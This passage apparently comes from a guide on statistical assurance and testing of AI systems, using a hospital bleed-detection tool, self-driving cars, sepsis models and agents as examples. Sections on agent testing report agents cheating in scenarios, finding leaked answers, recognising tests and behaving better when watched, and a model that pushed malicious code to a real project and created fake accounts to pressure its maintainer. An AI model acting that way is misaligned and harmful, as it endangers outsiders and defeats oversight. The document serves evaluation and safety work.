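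Littlewood and Strigini considered whether a good development process, formal proofs and a record of similar products could fill the gap that testing leaves, and found that each helps but falls far short. For example, if a company's method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of an eleventh success at only 11/12. More practically, they suggest designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. Under British nuclear guidance at the time, assessors could never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants had to have separate protection. For the hospital tool, the equivalent is a limit on how long any unflagged scan may wait.

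Their argument applies to extreme claims and is no reason to reject a well-tested claim that a tool misses fewer than 1 per cent of bleeds.

### What prior evidence can add

The calculations for 300 bleeds and 275 million miles use the test results as the only evidence. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which describes how likely different failure rates seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. But when failures are very rare, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors can justify a complete one.

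Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the prior beliefs she can defend, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is below this target", rather than a full prior distribution. The result is the most pessimistic conclusion that follows from any prior consistent with that statement.

Suppose she is 90 per cent confident, before any test, that the hospital tool misses at most one bleed in 1,000, and she wants to be 95 per cent confident that it misses at most one in 100. In the worst case, the tool either misses exactly one in 1,000 or misses just over one in 100. The odds in favour of the lower rate start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. Each bleed the tool catches multiplies those odds by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, so she needs 83 bleeds without a miss instead of 299. If she starts with 50 per cent confidence, she needs 326.

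Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to RAND's driving example. They supposed that a company aims to build cars 100 times safer than human drivers. If an assessor is already 90 per cent confident that it has succeeded, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show that the cars are at least as safe as people. If she is only 10 per cent confident, she needs 476 million, well above RAND's 275 million. (The comparison is loose, because the two kinds of "95 per cent confidence" mean different things.)

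An assessor whose prior belief is about whether cars are 100 times safer than human drivers can also never use the method to conclude that they are 200 times safer, however far the cars drive without a death. If a death occurs, the required distance can be billions of miles.

The argument therefore depends on where the 90 per cent came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at what fraction of similar systems, checked in a similar way, proved sound after long use. They also suggest relying on simple safety mechanisms that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings the car to a stop. A neural network that scores scans has no such verified part. For the hospital tool, a claim of 90 per cent confidence would usually be little more than a guess, and a reviewer should not accept fewer tests on the strength of it unless the provider can produce the track record behind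 it.

### Independence, and the 3,000 prompts that are worth 545

All of these results assume that the tests are independent, but tests of AI systems often aren't. Suppose a developer writes 300 prompt templates and makes ten variants of each, changing only a name or a detail. The developer tests a chatbot on all 3,000 prompts and sees no failures. The 3/n rule would put the failure rate below 0.1 per cent if the tests were independent, but a chatbot that handles one variant of a template safely will probably handle the other nine safely too.

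Survey statisticians correct for correlated cases with the design effect, a formula from Leslie Kish that *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to tests of language models. The design effect is 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. With 10 cases in each group and a ρ of 0.5, it is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. Dividing 3,000 cases by 5.5 gives an effective sample of about 545, which raises the bound on the failure rate from 0.1 to about 0.55 per cent.

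Adding more variants of each template barely helps, because 300 templates with this correlation never provide more evidence than 600 independent prompts. To get back to 0.1 per cent with ten variants each, the developer would need 1,650 templates. The formula is also only an approximation here, and the developer cannot estimate ρ from a test with no failures, so must take it from earlier tests in which some prompts failed.

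Real benchmarks can have much larger design effects than this example. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance advice, generates its questions from a set of rules, with about 45 questions per rule and a correlation of about 0.9 between results on questions from the same rule. The design effect is therefore about 40, and the effective sample is only about 130 questions. After correction for this clustering, the benchmark could no longer separate its three leading models.

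Running the same prompt many times measures how much a chatbot's answers vary by chance. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, matched the majority verdict of 20 runs for only 92.5 per cent of prompts. Repeats therefore make the verdict on each prompt more reliable, but they don't show how the model handles untested prompts.

Published results often omit the information readers need to make these corrections. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined results at or near zero reported by AI developers. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Neither number can be used directly in the 3/n rule. A "0%" reported on its own is even less useful because it may be rounded.

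Dependence also matters in continuous operation. For example, a car that enters heavy rain may make several mistakes in a row. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that a clean record sometimes justifies less confidence than a record with some failures. A system that fails in long bursts also has long stretches without failures, and a clean record may come from one of those stretches. A failure that ends at once is evidence that the system does not fail in long bursts.

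### Representative cases and missed failures

The 3/n rule also assumes that test cases arrive in the same mix as real ones. Suppose the tool misses 20 per cent of thin bleeds and 1 per cent of the rest. If 5 per cent of the bleeds in the test are thin, the tool will miss about 2 per cent overall. In a town where 20 per cent of bleeds are thin, it will miss almost 5 per cent. A larger test with the same mix would estimate the 2 per cent figure more precisely, but that figure would still be wrong for the town. The average rate also doesn't predict how often the tool will fail against an attacker who picks the worst case every time.

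Someone also has to notice each failure. If the people or programs that check the results catch only 80 per cent of failures, 300 cases with no recorded failures support a bound of 1.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Failures of the hospital tool are harder to count, because a bleed that both the tool and the radiologist miss is not recorded as a failure. Later scans and patients' outcomes can reveal some of these bleeds, so a reviewer should ask whether the provider checked those scans and outcomes.

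Developers of chatbots often use another AI model as the judge, but asking it to judge the same item several times does little to correct its mistakes, because it tends to repeat them. On one set of problems with known answers, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten judgements of the same item by the same model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent judgements.

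Records should state which kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that logs that don't separate misses from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. They also point out that the truth can be hard to establish when a safety monitor makes a car brake and no collision follows, because nobody directly observes whether the car needed to brake.

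### What an update does to the evidence

Finally, the rule assumes that the system stays the same. On the strictest view, any update resets n to zero. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the system.

Providers usually reply that the new version is at least as good as the old one. Regulators accept arguments of this form, including in the American route to market for medical devices that resemble one already on sale. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) derives a worst case that shows how much a little doubt about this claim can raise the expected failure rate. Suppose the hospital knows that the old version missed one bleed in 1,000 and is 90 per cent confident that the new one is no worse. Before anyone tests the new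 version, its expected miss rate could be as high as 10 per cent, because the remaining 10 per cent of belief allows for the possibility that it misses every bleed.

They also warn that using the old version's record as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even if the new version is certainly better. An improvement may turn an obvious fault that tests would soon expose into a subtle one that they miss.

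Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles a car must drive after an update if it had driven 69 million miles without a death beforehand. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no more miles. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident, it needs about 19 million, and at 80 per cent, about 170 million. The last figure exceeds 69 million because the strong prior belief about the old version carries over only in part.

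Similarly, evidence from one setting can carry over to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving. If the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones.

The hospital tool is easier to retest than a car, because its provider can run old scans again. If an update changes only the screen layout, the provider can show that both versions give every stored scan the same score, so the old results still apply. If the update changes the weights, the provider can run the new version on all the stored scans that show bleeds and count the misses again. That count is valid only if nobody used those scans to train the new version or to choose it from several candidates.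 This is hard to guarantee after a few updates, so the provider should keep adding scans that its developers have never seen.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter routine for AI agents that modify their own settings. The developer tests each proposed change and a fixed reference version side by side on fresh cases, checks the automatic evaluator against a more trustworthy procedure, and releases the change to a limited group first. In the paper's simulation, a developer who skipped the check on the evaluator accepted harmful updates because the evaluator scored them too high.

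## Tests of performance and behaviour before release

A test on 300 bleeds supports a claim about the hospital tool only if the provider chose the right scans, measures and software version. The provider makes most of these choices before anyone runs the test, and should record each one so that a reviewer can check it later.

| Step | Record it should leave |
|---|---|
| State the operating conditions | A dated list of users, inputs and settings, with the number of test cases for each |
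| Fix the acceptance criteria | A signed test plan with the rule for passing and the treatment of unreadable cases |
| Keep the test data separate | The origin of each case, the people who could open the data, and a log of every use |
| Choose measures that reflect harm | The formula for each measure and the raw result for every case |
| Report subgroups and uncertainty | Counts and confidence intervals for each group named in the plan |
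| Test the whole system with its users | The tasks, the participants, their errors, and the effects of failed parts |
| Match the tested version to the released one | Fingerprints of all files at the time of the test and again after installation |

### Designing the test

The operating conditions determine which cases belong in the test. If the provider lists six scanner models, the test needs scans from all six, and counting the scans from each model will show whether one contributed only three. The test also needs cases from excluded conditions. If the tool is not intended for children, someone will eventually send it a child's scan anyway, and it should visibly refuse the scan instead of scoring it.

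The acceptance criteria should limit both missed bleeds and false alarms, because a provider can always reduce one by moving the threshold and accepting more of the other. For a hospital with 10,000 head scans a year, 200 of them with a bleed, the plan might require the tool to catch at least 90 per cent of bleeds and flag at most 10 per cent of healthy scans. A tool that barely met both criteria would flag 180 bleeds and 980 healthy scans. More than five in six flags would be false, and radiologists might stop hurrying to read the flagged scans.

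The plan also has to cover cases that are awkward to score. Suppose the tool rejects 15 of 300 scans with bleeds as unreadable and catches 270 of the remaining 285. Its detection rate is 94.7 per cent if the provider leaves out the rejected scans and 90 per cent if it counts them as misses. The lower figure is closer to what patients experience, because a rejected scan stays in the ordinary queue.

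Test data are separate only if nobody used them to build the tool or to choose between versions of it. Medical data often leak when a patient has two scans and one ends up in the training set and the other in the test set, so the provider should divide the data by patient. Data can also leak when a team uses the same test set to compare versions. If 20 versions would each catch 90 per cent of bleeds in the long run, and the team scores them all on the same 200 bleeds, the best will score about 94 per cent by luck alone, assuming their errors are unrelated. Versions of one tool tend to miss the same bleeds, which weakens the effect, but the provider should still choose a version on one set of scans and test it on another. A log of every use of the data lets a reviewer check that it did.

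The share of bleeds the tool catches measures harm only indirectly, because the harm comes from delay. If each scan takes ten minutes to read, a false alarm that moves one scan ahead of six others delays each of those six patients by ten minutes, and one of them may have a torn aorta. The provider can replay a week of real arrivals with and without the tool and compare how long each patient would have waited.

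An average can hide poor performance on some types of case. In a test with 200 bleeds, the tool might catch 174 of 180 ordinary bleeds and 14 of 20 thin ones, for an overall detection rate of 94 per cent. Its rate for thin bleeds is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 46 to 88 per cent. The tool is almost certainly worse at thin bleeds, but the test is too small to show how much worse. The test plan should name such groups in advance, because anyone who checks enough groups afterwards will find a bad one by chance.

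A test with users should check whether the tool changes how radiologists work. The provider could ask radiologists to work through simulated shifts with and without the tool, include some scans with bleeds that the tool misses, and record how long those scans wait to be read. Questionnaires are weaker evidence, since a radiologist may like a tool that makes her less careful.

Finally, someone has to confirm that the hospital received the version that passed the tests. The provider should record a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if the file does, for the weights, the threshold, the code that prepares the images and every data file the tool reads, since the CrowdStrike crash came from a data file. Hospital staff can recompute the hashes after installation and check that they match. A buyer that uses a model over the internet cannot do this, so it should ask for a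 fixed version and rerun some of the tests from time to time.

### Two government lists

Australia's technical standard for AI in government agencies includes a short list of tests. Under the Australian Government's *Statement 28*, agencies must:

- measure response times and the use of computing resources under various loads;
- test safety measures through negative testing, failure testing and fault injection;
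- test reliability through stress testing over an extended period, with unusual cases and extreme conditions.

Negative testing means giving a system inputs it should reject. For the hospital tool, these could include a knee scan, an empty file and a scan with another patient's name. Fault injection means breaking something on purpose, for instance by filling the server's disk while a scan is arriving. In a stress test, the provider could send the tool three times the normal number of scans for several days and check whether any are lost or delayed. The standard recommends red-teaming but does not require it.

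These requirements have no numerical thresholds. One agency could run its stress test for a weekend and another for a month, and both would comply. The standard also doesn't specify how many lost scans are too many.

The standard gives better guidance on procedure. *Evaluate*, the Australian Government's overview of the testing stage, limits formal testing to systems with a formal version number, and the results inform the decision to deploy. It notes that agencies may have to install a purchased system in their own environment before formal testing can start. It warns that a system that learns during use changes its behaviour without getting a new version number, so agencies should ask suppliers whether their system does this.

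The UK's cross-government framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, is much broader. It lists 21 quality attributes, from security to accessibility, and nine modules of tests:

- data and inputs;
- functions;
- bias and fairness;
- explanations and transparency;
- robustness and attacks;
- speed and efficiency;
- integration with other systems;
- user acceptance and ethical review;
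- monitoring after release.

Teams document their performance targets at the planning stage. Before release, they compile the results for each attribute and recommend whether to proceed, proceed with conditions or do more work. The framework also includes practical measures that other lists omit, such as how long it takes to shut the system down completely and how often staff override its decisions. Under the framework, a high override rate is a possible sign of distrust or poor performance. A very low rate should also concern reviewers, because it may mean that staff have stopped checking the system's decisions.

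The framework is, in its own words, "not a checklist or a rigid standard", and its numbers are examples. One sample result has 90 per cent accuracy against a 90 per cent target, and another has no crashes in 24 hours. Departments set their own targets in proportion to the risk. This is reasonable for a document that covers everything from eligibility rules to medical images, but a department could copy the sample numbers without asking whether they suit its own system. The samples also omit the size of the test. In one of them, a model misses 5 per cent of true cases in one group and 9 per cent in another. With fewer than about 300 true cases in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

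### Why testing the parts is not enough for agents

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, using tools such as databases, web browsers or booking systems. Suppose the hospital tool's provider adds an agent that reads the referral note, looks up the patient's latest scan and pages a surgeon if the case seems urgent. Every part would pass its own test, since the search function returns the latest scan on file and the summariser describes it correctly. But today's scan is still uploading, so the agent uses yesterday's and does not page the surgeon.

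Small error rates also add up over many steps. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, completes all 20 without an error only 82 per cent of the time. Real agents sometimes correct their errors and sometimes build on them, so multiplying the success rates of the steps cannot replace testing the whole task.

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, describe five ways in which agents strain the usual methods of testing software:

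- An agent may take different actions from the same starting point, so testers have to decide how much variation is acceptable.
- Many failures come from the way the planner, memory, tools and users interact.
- Goals such as "escalate appropriately" depend on context, and nobody can fully specify them as pairs of inputs and outputs.
- Outside services, data and people's responses keep changing.
- Behaviour can drift as the agent's memory fills up or its provider updates it.

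Testers therefore have to judge the steps an agent takes as well as the result. The hospital agent might page the right surgeon in two runs but also open forty other patients' records in one of them. A benchmark that scores only completed tasks would rate the runs equally. Mirto and colleagues criticise AgentBench, an early and influential test of agents, for this. The provider should write down the hospital agent's permitted actions before the test and keep a full log of every run.

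### The gap between the rules and the research

To find out how researchers test agents, Mirto and colleagues searched five databases for papers from January 2019 to March 2026. One reviewer screened 4,767 records, along with 49 papers found in other ways, and kept 262. The team classed 105 of these as mainly about behaviour, 61 about safety, 47 about multi-agent systems, 35 about regulation and only 14 about whether evidence about an agent stays valid over time.

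Of the 105 papers on behaviour, 97 contributed a scored benchmark and none contributed an assurance case. Researchers have done little to connect agents' scores to a claim that an agent is fit for a particular use.

Regulators already expect such a connection, at least for medical devices. EU law requires manufacturers to keep collecting evidence after release, and the FDA has final guidance on planning changes to an AI device in advance. Mirto and colleagues conclude that governance documents state what developers must show, but the methods for showing it are scattered across separate research fields. The hospital agent's provider would know that it needs evidence after each update, but would find few established tests that produce it.

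The counts measure researchers' attention, and the team did not assess the quality of the papers. Nobody double-checked the papers that the single reviewer rejected. The share of papers on regulation depends heavily on one engineering database, IEEE Xplore, and falls from 13 to 4 per cent without the papers found only there. The shortage of work on validity over time is a more reliable finding, because that group was still the smallest, or tied for smallest, when the team recounted the five groups using different selections of papers and a second reviewer's labels.

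### Comparing how often agents cheat

Suppose a testing company puts several AI agents through the same 25 scenarios and counts how often each one cheats. The best agent cheats in 1 per cent of runs, the second best in 4 per cent and the worst in 60 per cent.

The largest differences are probably not due to a few unusual scenarios. If each scenario had the same number of runs, the worst agent must have cheated in at least 15 of the 25 scenarios.

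The gap between the two best agents is less informative. If each scenario were run equally often, an agent that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4 per cent. A buyer would want to know whether a low score comes from one bad scenario or from occasional cheating in all of them, because the remedies differ. Even if an agent never cheated in 25 scenarios drawn at random from a larger collection, it could still cheat in up to 11 per cent of that collection.

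A model's behaviour can differ greatly between sets of test scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to people outside the exercise (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did, and Anthropic's Opus 5 did in 1 per cent of runs. AISI also started models partway through a simulated replay of a real incident, when another model was about to submit malicious code to an outside developer's project. Both GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 frequently went ahead with that attack.

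A company whose agents often take over half-finished work should pay more attention to the replay than to the average over 100 exercises. A comparison over 25 scenarios can be a good reason to prefer some agents for similar tasks, but a hospital cannot use it to estimate how often an agent will cheat there. The hospital could write its own scenarios, in which doing the task honestly is slow or impossible and a forbidden shortcut is available. For example, it could ask the agent to get a scan read within five minutes when no radiologist is free, and check whether the agent marks the scan as read.

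### Leaked answers, weak effort and faulty scoring

A test also measures the wrong thing if its answers were in the model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of new problems, but was trained on the answers to a fifth of the test. If it gets all of those right and 60 per cent of the rest, it will score 68 per cent. Mirto and colleagues cite two benchmarks, SWE-rebench and ITBench, as evidence that replacing old problems with new ones can change how models rank.

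Agents can also find answers during the test. NIST calls this solution contamination, where an agent solves a task using information that the testers did not intend it to have and that it would lack in the real situation. NIST searched the logs of earlier tests for such cases and had people confirm each successful instance, but it warns that it may have missed some. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping test items private, writing new ones after training ends and blocking websites that hold the answers. A reviewer should ask which of these steps they took and whether anyone searched the logs for contamination.

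A low score may also mean that the testers did not try hard enough to draw out what the model can do. *Updates on AISI's work*, UK AISI's list of its publications, reports that standard tests cap the computing power an agent can use, and that raising the cap changes the agent's measured ability. A cap that matches normal use is fair for an ordinary product. But if a developer claims that a model is too weak to do something dangerous, a low cap makes the claim look stronger than it is. The developer should report scores at several levels of computing power. If scores are still rising at the highest level, the test has not found the model's limit.

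Testers may switch off a model's safeguards to find out the worst it could do. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with some safety filters disabled and, at the time, also gave them access to the open internet. Results from such tests do not measure how often the released product would cause harm, because the tested model lacks its usual protections. Reports should state which configuration the testers used.

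Scoring can also fail. The UK government's framework gives the example of a cleaning robot that exploits its scoring by staying near its charging dock instead of cleaning. In a study of cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, UK AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. Another AI model read the logs and labelled the cheating. Researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false positives, and compared its labels with examples people had identified by hand. The monitor could still miss cases, so the institute treats its results as lower bounds.

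False accusations matter most for models that rarely cheat. If a monitor wrongly flags one honest run in 100, a model that never cheats will score 1 per cent, and readers cannot tell from the score alone that it was honest. People therefore need to check the flagged runs when ranking models with such low rates. The rate also doesn't measure how much harm each instance of cheating causes. The Decoder, a news site, reports that AISI warned the consequences of cheating could grow with a model's abilities even if the rate stays the same.

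### Models that recognise a test

Some models can detect that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes tests of capability, which examine what a model can do, from tests of alignment, which examine what it will do. A model's ability to detect testing matters more in tests of alignment.

AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) summarises an incident in July 2026 in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No harm resulted. AISI then built 100 simulated exercises, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 per cent, and Opus 5.5 never did.

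But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to mention in their written reasoning that they might be in an alignment test, although Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models attack less because their training improved or because they recognise the test.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Suppose a model makes no attacks in 100 runs but recognises the test in 90 of them. If a reviewer counts only the other ten, the model's attack rate when it does not recognise a test could be as high as 26 per cent. Even that figure may be too low, because the model may have recognised the test in some of those ten runs without mentioning it. When researchers asked Mythos 5 about the purpose of the exercise, it identified it as a test of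 alignment 45 per cent of the time.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes its targets are imaginary might attack them in a simulation but leave real people alone. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of runs, but in 89 per cent it correctly stated that the results from its tools were fabricated.

Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend that testers treat such attacks as important evidence. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated when they were real, so testers can't rely on a model to attack only when nobody can get hurt. The attacks also broke the rules of the exercise, whether or not the targets were real. The recommendation seems right, although the 32 per cent should not be used to predict how often GPT-6 Astra would attack real people. Bad behaviour in a test the model recognises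 shows that it is capable of that behaviour and willing in at least some circumstances. Good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence, because the model may have behaved well only because it knew it was being watched.

### Replies and remedies

Anthropic accepted part of the blame for the July incident and for separate incidents in tests by one of its partners. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two problems with its models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and AISI is giving METR access to its own logs.

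Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because they were better trained or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both explanations may be true, and the 100 exercises cannot distinguish between them.

AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the internet, and the model took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs. Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI has also added monitoring and strengthened the barriers around its tests.

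In the partner's tests, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. Anthropic searched its logs for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million logs this picked out. Anthropic found the four incidents it already knew of and no others as serious. Testers should check for internet access before the first run and keep the result, because a false description of the environment can endanger outsiders and makes the model's behaviour hard to interpret.

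It is harder to stop models from recognising tests. In an experiment that AISI describes in its list of publications, researchers tried to remove clues from a closed test environment. An agent called OpenClaw working there still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. AISI is now trying to make its simulations more realistic.

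Until tests are harder to recognise, developers should report, with every result about a model's behaviour, how often the model mentioned or identified the test. They should also give separate results for the runs in which it did and did not. They can also build tests from records of real work, using simulated tools, and compare the results with logs of the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

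## Tests under changed conditions

The hospital tool's detection rate can fall without anyone changing the tool. Suppose it finds 95 per cent of bleeds on scanner A and 70 per cent on scanner B, and 5 per cent of the hospital's bleeds appear on scanner B. Overall, it finds 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 70 = 93.75 per cent of bleeds. If the hospital starts to use scanner B more, so that its share of bleeds rises to 30 per cent, the tool finds 0.70 × 95 + 0.30 × 70 = 87.5 per cent and misses one bleed in eight instead of one in 16.

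If the provider promised 90 per cent, the tool falls below that once scanner B's share passes 20 per cent. A reviewer can work this out in advance only if the provider reports results for each scanner separately and tested enough bleeds on each.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x be a scan and y the correct answer, bleed or no bleed. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* defines a shift as a change in the joint distribution of x and y, that is, in how often each combination of scan and answer occurs. A shift can happen in three basic ways, though real shifts often mix them.

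| What changes | What stays the same | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs, P(x) | The answer for a given scan, P(y given x) | The hospital buys a new scanner |
| The frequency of the condition, P(y) | How bleeds and healthy heads look, P(x given y) | The hospital becomes a trauma centre, and bleeds rise from 2 to 6 per cent of scans |
| The relation between input and answer, P(y given x) | The mix of scans, P(x) | Radiologists start to count faint traces of old blood that they used to ignore |

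The hospital can detect a change in the mix of inputs without knowing any correct answers, because it has the scanner models, patients' ages and images on file.

A change in frequency is harder to identify. If the tool flags 90 per cent of bleeds and 10 per cent of healthy scans, a rise in bleeds from 2 to 6 per cent of scans raises the share of scans flagged from 11.6 to 14.8 per cent. The hospital can see that rise, but a new scanner that causes more false alarms could produce the same one. The increase in bleeds also raises the share of flags that are correct from about 15 to 36 per cent, while the detection rate stays at 90 per cent.

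If radiologists change what they count as a bleed, the scans and the model's scores do not change, so testers can detect the shift only by checking the scores against scans labelled under the new definition.

### External validation

External validation means testing a system on data from places not involved in its development. The best-known case is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, offered the tool, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

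In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that the tool had an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 stays in their own hospital. At the alert threshold they examined, it missed 67 per cent of the 2,552 sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays. About 12 per cent of those alerts were right.

Differences between patients may not explain the whole drop at Michigan, because the definition of sepsis had changed too. According to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news release from the University of Michigan's health-policy institute (IHPI), Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated them from when clinicians intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Predicting sepsis is of little use once a doctor has ordered antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers,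 said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but answered a less useful question. A reviewer should therefore check how a validation study defined the correct answer before comparing its result with the provider's.

Later tests at other sites gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the same tool. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the tool did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

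Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The old version, running silently on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84. This is an improvement, but the score at which the new version caught 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alerts than it expected or detect far fewer cases. All four sites had tuned the new version, so the study doesn't show how it performs untuned.

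An external validation can also be too narrow. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial brain-bleed tool on consecutive emergency patients, but all the scans came from one scanner over three months. The results are useful to the hospital that owns the scanner. Buyers choosing between products can learn more from a comparison like *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026), which ran three tools on the same 4,027 scans. Differences between patients therefore cannot explain differences between the tools.

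*Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* found that, across 51 studies, machine and deep learning tools detected an average of 94.5 per cent of bleeds. A buyer can't assume that a tool will match that average locally. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81 per cent performed worse on external data, and nearly a quarter had a drop in AUC of at least 0.1.

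A model may perform worse at a new hospital because it transfers badly or because the patients there are harder to assess. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) distinguishes these explanations by scoring how closely each new patient resembles those in the development data, then measuring performance separately for similar and dissimilar patients. If the model does well on the similar patients, the provider may be able to improve its performance on the others with more varied training data. The provider should use the distinction to decide how to fix the model and shouldn't treat it as an excuse for the poor result, because patients whose bleeds the model misses remain at risk until it improves.

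### Time splits, corrupted images and simulation

A provider without a second hospital to test on can split its data by time. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records from seven Toronto hospitals to train a model that predicts death within two weeks. They trained it on patients from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on patients from 2019 and 2020. A random split would have put patients from the same months in both the training and test sets, which would have hidden gradual changes.

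But a time split covers only the changes that occurred during the test period. If the Toronto data had stopped in December 2019, the test would not have covered the pandemic. According to *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, users had to switch off a widely used sepsis alert during the pandemic because it did not work properly for the new mix of patients.

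Graded corruption means damaging test images by increasing amounts and recording how accuracy falls. It takes few resources, and the correct answers usually stay the same. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) found that mild damage of one kind can reduce accuracy more than severe damage of another. They tested 11 models that answer questions about images, using 133 kinds and degrees of damage. On one benchmark, severe darkening lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while a mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 most severe corruptions. The provider of the hospital tool should therefore test each kind of damage at every level, and include routine technical changes such as resizing, which can happen whenever someone updates the software that handles the images.

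The provider can use simulation to produce conditions it has never recorded. For example, it could add artificial bleeds to healthy scans or imitate the noise of a scanner it doesn't own. It is hard to know whether the simulated cases resemble real ones. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) had a language model rewrite image captions, generated pictures from the new captions, and used an object detector to check that the original object was still there. Accuracy fell by about 45 per cent for image classifiers and 23 per cent for models that answer questions about images.

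Those figures don't predict failure rates in ordinary use, because the method deliberately builds on the pictures that are hardest for a weaker model. Its plausibility check also applies to the caption's wording, and one caption that passed describes a dragonfly on a porcelain teacup, surrounded by tiny orbiting planets. Tests like this are good for finding weaknesses, which the provider should then look for in real data.

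### Proofs and statistical guarantees

A test on corrupted scans samples a few of the possible changes, whereas a formal proof covers all of them within a stated limit. The proof usually shows that the tool's decision on a particular scan stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε.

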